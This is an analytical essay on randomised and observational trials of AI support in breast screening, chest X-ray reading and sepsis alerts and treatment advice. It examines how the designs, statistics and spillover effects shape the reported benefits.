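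The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its goal. This range is compatible with AI-supported reading reducing interval cancers by 35% or increasing them by 18%. The *p*-value for the difference was 0.41, so if AI had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between 82 and 93 would still arise about 40% of the time.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless leads with the fall in interval cancers. It adds that fewer interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 versus 89), large (38 versus 48) or of an aggressive subtype (43 versus 59). These gaps are parts of the same small and uncertain difference, so they are not evidence of a further effect, and Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive.

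By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000. England's EDITH trial, which comes closer to that size, has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

A programme short of radiologists has a good reason to adopt AI even if interval cancers do not fall, provided that they do not rise and radiologists do little more than half the readings. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel makes the stronger claim that MASAI confirms a role for AI-supported reading, though it acknowledges that the fall in interval cancers was not significant. Many Swedish regions have already started to use AI-supported reading, according to Lund University.

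### Where the higher sensitivity comes from

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, and it is easy to read it as proof that radiologists with AI missed fewer cancers. The calculation is simple. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

- With AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- Without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

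Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

The denominators are more puzzling. Random assignment should have given the two groups almost the same number of cancers, but the researchers counted 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of 65. The most likely explanation is that many women in the control group had cancers that neither they nor the radiologists had noticed after two years. If so, AI-supported reading found some cancers more than two years before they would have caused symptoms, which could be a benefit. But some of the 65 may be overdiagnosed cancers that would never have caused symptoms, and detecting either kind raises sensitivity as measured here.

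The next screening round should help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. If AI found cancers early, radiologists should find more cancers among the control women in that round, and the totals should converge. If AI mostly added overdiagnosis, the gap should persist. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told AuntMinnie that the team plans to study that round (Allegretto, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*).

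### The effect of a workflow

MASAI compares two ways of running a service, so its result is a workflow effect. The reader studies aim at something narrower, an advice effect, which is the change that AI output causes in a reader's decisions when everything else stays the same. Write *D* for the number of cancers found per 1,000 women. The workflow effect on detection is then the sum of two parts:

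*D*(AI, fewer readings) − *D*(no AI, two readers) = [*D*(AI, two readers) − *D*(no AI, two readers)] + [*D*(AI, fewer readings) − *D*(AI, two readers)]

The first bracket is the advice effect, and the second is the effect of removing the second reader from examinations with lower scores. MASAI measured only the left-hand side, about 1.4 extra cancers detected per 1,000, because no group had both AI and two readers for every examination.

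Removing a reader is unlikely to find more cancers, so the second bracket is probably zero or negative. In that case the advice effect was at least 1.4 per 1,000, and MASAI is good evidence that the AI output helped radiologists find cancers. This is an inference, and it could be wrong because two radiologists who know that a colleague will read the same image may each search less carefully than one who reads alone. The "advice" also combined the overall score, the marks and the instruction to recall the highest-risk women, and the trial cannot show which of these produced the effect.

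Lång told AuntMinnie that the team is now running the AI on the control group's images too, which could better separate the results for examinations with low and high scores. Two readers assessed examinations that scored 10 in both groups, so comparing only those would remove the difference in staffing. Comparing examinations with lower scores would show whether one radiologist, reassured by a low score, misses cancers that two unaided radiologists find.

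### PRAIM: radiologists who chose when to use AI

In Germany, two radiologists read every mammogram whether or not AI was involved, which avoids the staffing problem. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 German sites in a study called PRAIM. Radiologists chose whether to open each examination in software from Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers opened it in the software, and in more than half of the AI-supported examinations only one reader did.

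The software tags a little over half of all examinations as normal, and radiologists see the tag before they start. It also has a "safety net" for the 1.5% that it rates most suspicious. The radiologist first reads these without help, and an alert marking the suspicious region appears only if she calls the examination normal. Eisemann and colleagues argue that this order limits automation bias where it might cause false alarms, while automation bias from the normal tags may help prevent them.

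Letting radiologists choose which viewer to use biased the comparison. Some used Vara's viewer for the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. This left too many of the difficult examinations in the unaided group. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis and weight the examinations so that both groups had the same mix of reader pairs and AI predictions.

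| PRAIM, per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection, to 17.6%, and turns a 16% rise in recalls into a slight fall, so the results depend heavily on whether the adjustment is right. The researchers tested it with a placebo analysis, in which they looked for an effect where there should be none. They found a difference of 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%. The test therefore can't rule out a bias more than half as large as the reported gain.

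In PRAIM, unlike MASAI, the software also analysed the unaided examinations and kept its output hidden, which makes it possible to look for cancers missed through false reassurance. Among examinations the software tagged as normal, radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 women without AI, but only 20 in 154,891 women with it. At the unaided rate, the AI group would have found about 36. The shortfall of about 16 resembles the errors of omission in the reader studies, but it is weak evidence because the counts are small and unadjusted, and different radiologists contributed to the two groups. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of these women (1.2% against 1.1%), so they were not simply accepting the normal tag.

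Even if the loss is real, the gain from the alerts appears to be much larger. The safety net appeared for 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted about half of the alerts. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues state that radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204, which seems slightly overstated because the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Still, a gain close to 204 against a loss of 16 is the kind of trade-off the trialists have in mind.

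The types of cancer found are less encouraging than in MASAI. About 60% of the extra cancers, which amounted to one per 1,000 women, were in situ. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8% (interval −4.3% to 21.3%), so chance could explain the increase. The 2025 paper gives no figures for interval cancers, so it is hard to know how much of the extra detection helps patients.

### Isolating the reader, or leaving her out

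South Korean researchers came closer to measuring the effect of AI advice in AI-STREAM. South Korea's screening programme uses a single reader, unlike the European programmes. *The AI-STREAM Study* describes the main comparison, in which the same breast radiologist read each mammogram without AI and then again with it. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) reports that among 24,543 women, radiologists found 123 cancers without AI and 140 with it, a gain of 13.8%. Recalls did not change significantly.

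Staffing cannot explain this gain, but the second look could, and AI-STREAM had no group that reread the mammograms without help.

The design may also conceal harm. The radiologist decided whom to recall after seeing the AI output. If the radiologist dropped a correct suspicion at that point, the woman would have gone home without further tests, and her cancer would have counted for neither reading. So although the aided readings are credited with all 140 cancers found at screening, radiologists may have dismissed others because of the AI output. Only follow-up for interval cancers could reveal those cases.

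ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, withheld the AI output from radiologists during their first reading. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists and the AI judged each examination independently, and any examination above a set AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist was suspicious. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could compare AI plus one radiologist with two radiologists. According to Eisemann and colleagues, AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers (interval 0% to 9%), with 4% fewer recalls.

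In that arrangement the AI acts as another reader, and its output influences people only at the consensus meeting, so it can neither mislead nor help a radiologist on her first reading. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI had a larger gain partly because its radiologists saw the scores and marks while reading. That would be a reason not to withhold the output until the meeting, but the two studies also used different software, so comparing them can't show whether the explanation is right.

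A Spanish trial went furthest in removing radiologists from the reading process. Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, reports that AI alone cleared the roughly 70% of examinations with scores from 1 to 7, while two radiologists with AI support read the rest. No radiologist read the cleared examinations, so AI advice could not influence a radiologist's judgment for most women in this workflow. The researchers compared it with ordinary double reading in the same 31,000 women. The radiologists' workload fell by 64% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, but recalls also rose by 14.8%. According to the abstract by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, the increases came from ordinary digital mammography, while detection and recall stayed stable in tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

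AI can also change care without affecting how a radiologist reads images. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI identified high-risk women among those with negative mammograms. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among high-risk women who then had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This comparison measures the benefit of MRI for women whom the AI selected.

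*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies that used AI in different ways, covering about a million screens. Detection with AI was 1.01 times that of double reading, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.07, and recalls did not change. But some of the studies were retrospective. As Eisemann and colleagues point out, if only the AI flagged an old mammogram, nobody examined the woman further at the time, so researchers usually cannot tell whether it had found a cancer. AI could therefore still improve detection in programmes where radiologists act on its output, even though the pooled average is near 1.

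### General radiologists in the United States

In the US, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, and general radiologists rather than breast specialists read about 70% of screening mammograms. In July 2026, McCabe and colleagues published a study of 60 general radiologists and 35 specialists who began using software from DeepHealth, McCabe's employer. The study covered more than 577,000 mammograms at 109 sites, according to *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), a page on the company's website.

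The general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000, about the same as the specialists' rate with AI (4.76). Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that their recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.40%. Per 1,000 women, that is about 13 more recalls for one more cancer, a far worse ratio than in MASAI, where the extra recalls and extra cancers were nearly equal in number. The specialists' detection rate did not change significantly.

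The software marked suspicious areas while the radiologist read the mammogram. If the radiologist did not recall a woman whose mammogram the software rated suspicious, a breast imaging expert reviewed the examination in a step called "Safeguard Review". Some of the extra cancers credited to general radiologists may therefore be ones they missed and an expert found, so the results do not show that general radiologists with AI read as well as specialists. McCabe and colleagues also acknowledge that radiologists who knew about the review may have changed whom they recalled.

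The comparison was not randomised either. An earlier conference version, *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, describes it as comparing performance before and after the software was introduced. The reported rates are adjusted, but other changes over the same period could still contribute to the difference.

Taib's eye-tracking results had appeared in the same journal a week earlier. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane compares the two studies and argues that the human reader accounts for their different results. The study designs explain at least as much of the difference. Taib and colleagues chose cancers that the AI had missed, whereas McCabe and colleagues had no data on false negatives or interval cancers, so the American study could not show whether a low AI score led a general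 radiologist to overlook a cancer. The Safeguard Review would not catch such an error either, because it covers only mammograms that the AI flags as suspicious. Pesapane also recalls that US hospitals widely adopted older computer-aided detection because they assumed it would help, and that large studies later failed to show the benefit.

### Chest X-rays at a check-up and in an emergency

Two South Korean trials from 2023 tested AI on chest X-rays during patient care. They isolate the effect of AI advice better than MASAI does, because they randomized which patients' X-rays came with AI output, and the number of readers did not depend on whether it was shown.

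Nam, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *AI Improves Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs in a Health Screening Population*, randomly assigned 10,476 people who came for a health check-up to have their chest X-rays read with or without AI. One of three experienced radiologists read each X-ray. The main outcome was the detection of lung nodules that needed further action, confirmed on a CT scan. Radiologists found such nodules in 31 of the 5,238 people whose X-rays they read with AI and in 13 of the 5,238 whose X-rays they read without it. They reported a similar share of X-rays as positive in both groups, 2.3% with AI and 1.9% without.

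This trial is direct evidence that AI output can improve what radiologists find in practice. But the evidence comes from 44 people with nodules at one centre, and confirming a nodule required a CT scan, which people with a negative report had less reason to get. The trial is therefore a much better measure of how many nodules radiologists found than of how many they missed.

The emergency department trial found no benefit from AI. In *Conventional Versus Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, Hwang, Goo and colleagues (2023) randomised 3,576 patients with acute respiratory symptoms to have their X-rays read by on-duty trainee radiologists with or without AI. The researchers later used medical records to determine which patients had had acute chest disease. Sensitivity was about two thirds in both groups, and the false-positive rate was just under a fifth in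 both. With roughly 1,000 diseased patients, the trial could still have missed a gain or loss of about five percentage points in sensitivity.

The two trials may have produced different results because their tasks differed. A nodule at a check-up is small and rare, so a radiologist may overlook it, and a mark in the right place can be enough to help her. In a breathless patient, the abnormality is often easy to see but hard to interpret, because its meaning depends on the symptoms and history as much as on the image. This explanation would fit the null average result in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where radiologists also had to judge what they saw. But one trial used experienced radiologists and the other used trainees, and neither varied the task while keeping the readers the same.

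## Sepsis alerts and treatment advice, shown or withheld

A radiologist reads an unchanging image when she is ready. A sepsis alert interrupts a nurse or doctor who is probably busy with somebody else, and it concerns a patient whose condition may have changed since the last blood test. The alert has to be early as well as correct, because it is useless once the doctor has started antibiotics. But if it comes before the patient looks ill, staff may find nothing wrong at the bedside and dismiss it.

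Treatment can also hide whether an alert was right. A radiologist's opinion doesn't affect whether an image contains a cancer, but a doctor who responds to a sepsis alert may prevent the outcome it predicted. Suppose software flags 100 patients as heading for septic shock, the stage at which blood pressure falls dangerously low, and 40 of them would get there without early treatment. If staff act on the alerts and prevent half of those cases, the records will show 20 correct alerts and 80 false ones, even though 40 were correct. Preventing more cases would make the software look even less accurate.

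### Running the alert in silence

The software also records the time of each silent alert, so researchers can compare outcomes for flagged patients in both groups, measured from the time of the alert.

The silent group also gives a fairer test of the software's accuracy, because no treatment in that group was a response to an alert. Sjövall and Persson (2022), in *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients*, describe a trial in Malmö, Sweden, that used its silent group this way. The algorithm made predictions for all 305 patients but displayed them in only one group. The test is still imperfect, because doctors also treat patients on their own suspicions and so prevent some of the cases that a silent alert correctly predicted.

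Comparing flagged patients avoids a bias in many simpler studies, which compare patients diagnosed with sepsis before and after a hospital installs alerts. Suppose a hospital used to diagnose 100 cases a year, of whom 20 died. With alerts, staff do more tests and also diagnose 25 mild cases, of whom one dies. Mortality among diagnosed patients falls from 20% to 16.8%, although the alerts have not saved anybody. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 22 studies, includes only one randomised trial. It links alerts to 19% fewer deaths, according to AONL's *Sepsis alert systems in EDs tied to improved outcomes, study finds*, but it is unclear how much of that reduction comes from a change in who gets the diagnosis.

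A Stanford hospital ran a silent-alert trial, published in 2019, with 1,123 patients on its general wards. For patients with live alerts, the system sent a text page when they met fixed criteria for severe sepsis. The page went to a "crisis nurse", an intensive-care nurse who helps with patients who are getting worse anywhere in the hospital. On medical wards, it also went to the patient's doctor. Within three hours, doctors ordered new antibiotics for 35.0% of the 595 patients with live alerts and 36.7% of the 528 with silent ones. In-hospital mortality was 6.2% and 6.8%, respectively.

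A review of patients' records confirmed about 60% of the alerts, so accuracy was apparently not the problem. Two thirds of the patients in both groups were already on antibiotics when the alert came, and in many of the confirmed cases, doctors had diagnosed sepsis before the software did. Some doctors also disagreed with the hospital about treatment. Of 26 doctors surveyed about confirmed cases, only two had given the full recommended volume of fluid, and the others most often said they were afraid of overloading the patient.

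The trial is only weak evidence that such alerts do nothing. The researchers planned to include 3,000 patients, but the hospital's quality committee ended the trial early to switch the alert on for everyone. By a standard calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a 7-point fall in antibiotic orders to the 4-point rise the researchers had expected.

Alerts may help more in an emergency department, where most patients arrive untreated. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports a 2019 silent-alert trial of a prediction model from Epic, a maker of hospital record software. The 285 patients with live alerts received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the 313 with silent alerts. They also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with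 22.5, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review. The system also notified a pharmacist, so some of the gain may have come from having a second person follow up on the antibiotics.

The same review describes a trial in a Thai hospital where a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The model was very good at ranking patients by risk, with an AUC of 0.93, but treatment was already so fast that no prediction could have saved the typical patient much time.

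### A reminder to finish the job

Another trial, published in 2023, tested pages that reminded doctors of unfinished sepsis care and contained no diagnosis. Guidelines for sepsis recommend a "bundle" of tests and treatments within three hours, and busy staff often leave part of it undone. At a large referral hospital, a first alert prompted clinicians to say whether they thought a patient had sepsis. If they did, the software tracked the bundle and generated a reminder when any part was still missing less than an hour before its deadline. The hospital sent the reminders in alternate weeks and withheld them in the others.

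The software generated reminders for 1,377 patients. Doctors ordered the complete bundle on time for 29.6% of patients whose reminders were sent and 21.1% of those whose reminders were withheld, a gain of 8.5 points (95% interval 3.9 to 13.1). In the group whose reminders were sent, 22.7% of patients received the complete bundle on time, compared with 17.1% in the other group. Mortality was 8.4% with reminders sent and 8.3% with reminders withheld.

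Finishing the bundle could still matter despite the last figure, because the reminders led to complete care for only another 5.6% of patients. Even if complete care halved a patient's risk of death, overall mortality would fall by about 0.2 percentage points. A trial would need more than 400,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that.

The benefit per patient may also have been modest. Doctors stopped antibiotics within 48 hours for about a third of the patients, and about two thirds had no positive culture from any sample. Some patients probably had no bacterial infection, although a doctor had agreed that sepsis was likely. For them, the treatment that the reminder asked staff to finish was unnecessary.

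This result is the clearest evidence so far that a message can change what doctors do about sepsis. The reminder pointed out a specific task they had not done, while there was still time to do it, whereas the Stanford alert mostly gave them information they already had.

### SCREEN: the same death rate, or 15% lower?

The largest completed trial with published results is SCREEN, which covered 45 wards and about 60,000 adults in five Saudi hospitals, according to NEJM Clinician. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes its stepped-wedge design. At first, the alerts ran on every ward but were hidden from staff. The researchers then made them visible on a few wards at a time, in random order, until every ward had them.

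SCREEN tested an alert based on qSOFA, a simple bedside score, rather than on machine learning. The score counts three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Any two of them within 12 hours triggered the alert. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* explains that a message popped up in the patient's record and on a device carried by the ward's charge nurse. The nurse was to notify a doctor, who was to assess the patient. The researchers also trained the staff of each ward before switching on its alerts, so the trial measures the combined effect of the alerts and the training.

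Critical Care Reviews, a site that summarises trials, reports that 3.2% of the 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of the 30,613 on wards with silent alerts. The trial's main result, a 15% reduction in mortality with visible alerts (interval 7% to 23%), therefore comes entirely from the statistical adjustment.

That is less suspicious than it sounds. In a stepped-wedge trial, most of the silent-alert patients come early and most of the visible-alert patients come late, and SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, through the start of the pandemic. On admission, 11.8% of patients on wards with visible alerts had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% on the others. They were also more likely to have a weakened immune system. An invented example shows how a real benefit can vanish from the raw totals:

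| Deaths (invented) | Silent alerts | Visible alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Early period | 128 of 8,000 (1.6%) | 24 of 2,000 (1.2%) |
| Late period | 52 of 2,000 (2.6%) | 156 of 8,000 (1.95%) |
| Whole trial | 180 of 10,000 (1.8%) | 180 of 10,000 (1.8%) |

Mortality is a quarter lower with visible alerts in each period, but overall mortality is the same with or without them because most of the visible-alert patients came when everyone's risk was higher. Comparing patients within each period shows the benefit, but the researchers have to model how risk changed over time, and the pandemic did not affect every ward equally. Some wards temporarily became intensive care units, and the researchers had to leave out their data for those months.

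A rough calculation makes the 15% benefit look too large. Critical Care Reviews puts the benefit at one death avoided for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths avoided on the wards with visible alerts. Only 4,299 patients on those wards triggered an alert. Of these, 14.2% had a blood test for lactate, a sign that organs are short of oxygen, compared with 10.3% of patients with silent alerts. Intravenous fluids were given within 12 hours to 14.4%, compared with 6.8% of patients with silent alerts, a difference of about 330 patients. If the extra fluids explained the benefit, they would have saved about one life for every two extra patients treated, which is hard to believe.

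The alerts could have helped in other ways. The share of flagged patients who received new antibiotics during the ward stay rose from 72.2% to 80.8%, nurses may have watched patients more closely, and the training may have improved care for people who never triggered an alert. These treatment figures are also unadjusted, so the pandemic may distort them too. But the other outcomes only partly fit a large benefit. After adjustment, emergency calls for cardiac arrest or similar crises were more common with visible alerts (odds ratio 1.24), as were new dialysis (1.20) and infection with *Clostridioides difficile* (1.30), a gut infection that antibiotics often bring on. Fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure. Either the alerts did some harm as well as good, or the adjustment did not fully remove the differences between early and late patients.

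Nurses acknowledged 12% of the alerts for patients on the silent wards, so some of those alerts must have been visible. Many of the acknowledged alerts were probably for patients who had moved between wards. This flaw would bias the result in the opposite direction, making the measured effect smaller than the true one.

### A machine-learning alert for children

*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a smaller stepped-wedge trial that did test machine learning, in four paediatric emergency departments. The models used children's records on arrival and again after two hours to identify those who were not yet in shock but were likely to be soon. Among 1,331 visits with suspected sepsis, children received both antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of the suspicion in 39.0% of visits with the alerts and 38.9% without them.

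The two percentages are almost the same, but the adjusted odds ratio of 1.07 has an interval from 0.61 to 1.88. Starting from 38.9%, that interval corresponds to about 28% to 54% of children treated on time. The estimate for shock itself is just as imprecise, so the trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm.

The choice of outcome may also have hidden a benefit. The hour started when staff suspected sepsis. If an alert led a doctor to suspect sepsis and give antibiotics, both 40 minutes sooner, the child would be treated earlier but the measured interval would not change. The adjusted analysis of shock would have detected such a benefit if it were large, but it found none. Staff told interviewers that the alerts were valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using them six months after the trial.

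### When two groups share the same staff

The most striking result in this field comes from one of the smallest trials, a 2017 study by Shimabukuro and colleagues of a machine-learning alert for 142 intensive care patients. According to *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, 8.96% of the patients with alerts died in hospital, compared with 21.3% of those without, and the average stay fell from 13 days to 10.3. Those percentages amount to six deaths among 67 patients and 16 among 75. One more death in the alert group would have made the difference non-significant by a standard two-sided test.

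Besides chance, another concern is that alerts may help some patients at the expense of others. *Negative Spillover* (Mann, 2023) discusses a trial with this design and result as a possible example. Clinicians have limited time, especially in intensive care, so a doctor who responds to an alert for one patient has less time for other patients, some of whom may be in the control group.

Suppose that 20% of a unit's patients normally die. A trial shows alerts for half of the patients, and staff give them attention that the others would have received. Of the patients with alerts, 16% die, compared with 24% of the others. Alerts appear to cut mortality by eight percentage points, or a third, but overall mortality is still 20%. If the hospital then turns the alerts on for everybody, no group is left to take attention from, and mortality stays at 20%.

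Mann argues that spillover requires four conditions: the two groups must draw on the same resource, the resource must be scarce, the alert must change who gets it, and having less of it must affect the outcome. All four seem plausible in an intensive care unit, but the published result doesn't show whether spillover occurred. As one check, Mann suggests comparing the control patients with similar patients from before the trial. If the control patients did worse, the alerts may have harmed them.

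Spillover can also make an alert look less useful than it is. Early treatment might keep a patient from becoming critically ill, which would leave staff more time for the control patients. Mann thinks this is possible but gives more weight to the danger of overestimating benefits. Staff also carry a habit of watchfulness from one patient to the next, which helps control patients and so makes the alert look less useful too.

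The trials above differ in how exposed they are to competition between groups for care. At Stanford, the same crisis nurses served both groups, so competition for their time should have made the live alerts look better than they were, yet there was still no sign of a benefit. The emergency department trial of Epic's model had two groups of patients at a single centre, and some of its 0.7-hour gain could have come from control patients waiting longer. The reminder trial largely avoids the problem because it alternated by week, so patients who were in the hospital at the same time were mostly in the same group. In SCREEN, each ward had its own alert status, although wards in the same hospital presumably competed for intensive care beds.

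When randomising whole hospitals is impractical, Mann suggests giving the control patients an alarm system that goes off equally often. The alarms would then place the same demands on staff in both groups, and any difference in outcomes would come from which patients were flagged. This design tests whether the new alarm selects patients better than the old one. Unlike a silent-alert trial, it doesn't test whether having an alarm at all is worth the interruption.

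### TREWS and SEPTIC

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, is a machine-learning alert from Johns Hopkins and the company Bayesian Health. Five American hospitals used it for two years. It monitored 590,736 patients, according to the systematic review. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that clinicians evaluated nearly 90% of its alerts and confirmed 38% as sepsis. This was an exceptional response, since hospital staff often ignore alerts. TREWS flagged 82% of the 9,805 patients researchers later identified as having had sepsis.

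The effect of the alerts is much less clear, because nobody withheld them. The researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert was dismissed, confirmed later or never addressed. In the first group, the median time to an antibiotic order was nearly two hours shorter, and the researchers also reported lower mortality.

TREWS is good evidence that clinicians will respond to an alert they trust, but weak evidence that the alert saves lives. A doctor who confirms an alert has decided that the patient has sepsis and usually orders antibiotics, so confirmation and treatment would go together even if the alert influenced neither. Patients with obvious sepsis are also likely to get a fast confirmation, while those with confusing symptoms wait. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and how they presented, but records seldom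 capture everything that made a doctor hesitate. A comparison group whose alerts were hidden from doctors would have settled whether the alert itself helped, because it would have contained obvious and confusing cases in the same proportions.

SEPTIC, a trial in New York, withheld alerts on a much larger scale than the Stanford trial. Its alerts used SIRS criteria, a simple checklist of signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast pulse, so the trial, like SCREEN, did not involve machine learning. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* lists 25,668 patients in four groups. The alert was shown to the nurse in one group, to the doctor or other prescriber in another, to both in a third, and to neither in the fourth. A parallel trial on inpatients enrolled 12,284, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic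 Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients*.

This arrangement, a factorial design, uses every patient to estimate both effects. If *Y* is the average time to treatment in each group, then:

effect of alerting the nurse = ½ × [(*Y*(nurse) − *Y*(neither)) + (*Y*(both) − *Y*(doctor))]

In SEPTIC, comparing patients for whom both the nurse and the doctor got alerts with those for whom only the doctor did shows whether the nurse's alert adds any benefit. If it does not, a hospital could drop one of the two alerts and halve the interruptions. SEPTIC also excluded patients whose sepsis treatment was already under way, so late alerts should be less of a problem than they were in the Stanford trial.

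BiotechHunter's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* lists July 2024 as the emergency department trial's completion date. The trial directory Syfrah links to only one publication for the trial, its protocol, and the results do not seem to have been published.

### Treatment advice for six difficult patients

After diagnosing sepsis, doctors must decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested software that recommends a treatment for the next four hours. The software finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records, groups them by the treatment doctors gave, and recommends the treatment after which the smallest share of patients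 died. It chooses among twelve treatments, which combine four options for fluid with three for vasopressors.

The method can make a mild treatment look safer than it is, because doctors tend to give the mildest treatment to the patients who worry them least. And when 100 similar cases are spread over a dozen treatments, some of the death rates may be based on only a few patients.

The researchers first estimated how well the software's advice would have worked for 6,928 past patients. They gave extra weight to patients whose doctors had happened to do what the software would have recommended, and scored the results mainly by survival. Overall, the software's policy scored 2.97 points better than the doctors' decisions (interval 1.22 to 4.61). It scored 2.98 points worse for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, and 1.43 points worse for those whose plausible treatments differed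 widely. Chance could explain either deficit. But the software's score relative to the doctors' was significantly lower in both groups than among the remaining patients, so it seems to have been least useful in the cases where doctors would most want help.

The researchers wrote up six such cases as detailed vignettes. They recruited 228 American critical care physicians, who each decided on four cases and could do two more. The researchers hid the software's advice for one randomly chosen case, so unlike in several of the reader studies, the unaided decisions did not always come first or last. For the other cases, each physician saw one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

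Five experienced intensive care specialists had already rated every possible treatment for each patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the software's output. A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

| Advice shown | Optimal if physicians had always followed it | Optimal decisions observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.1% |
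| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |

Physicians shown a single recommendation did far better than they would have done by always following it. Sivaraman and colleagues describe this as overcoming poor advice, but always following poor advice is a weak standard for comparison. A hospital needs to know whether physicians do better with the software than without it. They were right 56.3% of the time with a single recommendation and 47.1% without the software, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077 after correcting for the number of comparisons).

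The evidence for a benefit is even weaker in the preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings. The odds ratio for a single recommendation against no advice was 1.22 (interval 0.89 to 1.67), compared with 1.69 in the published main analysis. The researchers changed the outcome to the share of optimal decisions because it is easier to interpret. That is true, but the change also made the result look more impressive. In both analyses, physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid.

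That last result surprised the researchers, who had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice by leaving them more of the thinking. Physicians who saw options to consider picked one of the listed treatments 38.5% of the time, while unaided physicians picked those same treatments 15.6% of the time. The effect was about as large when the list was poor as when it was good. Lists of options to avoid had little effect unless they included a good treatment, in which case the share of physicians choosing a treatment on the list fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

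### One step away from poor advice

To find out how physicians avoided the damage from poor recommendations, Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other. A plan is adjacent to the recommendation if it matches on one axis and is one step away on the other. In one vignette, the software recommended a plan adjacent to adding a vasopressor and avoiding fluids. Showing that recommendation raised the share of physicians who chose to add a vasopressor and avoid fluids by 18 percentage points.

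Across the six cases, showing the recommendation raised the share of physicians who chose exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%. This rise did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations, so physicians do not seem to have known when to accept the advice in full. The share choosing an adjacent plan rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the recommendation was poor, but fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. The difference between these two changes is highly significant, although the rise with poor recommendations is not significant on its own (*p* = 0.09).

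Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". In their account, when a recommendation conflicts with a physician's plan, she looks at the patient again, accepts part of the recommendation and corrects the rest. Physicians often took the software's advice on fluid, where the right answer is less settled, and changed its advice on vasopressors. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were much more likely to be optimal than more distant ones, so moving partway was a good idea.

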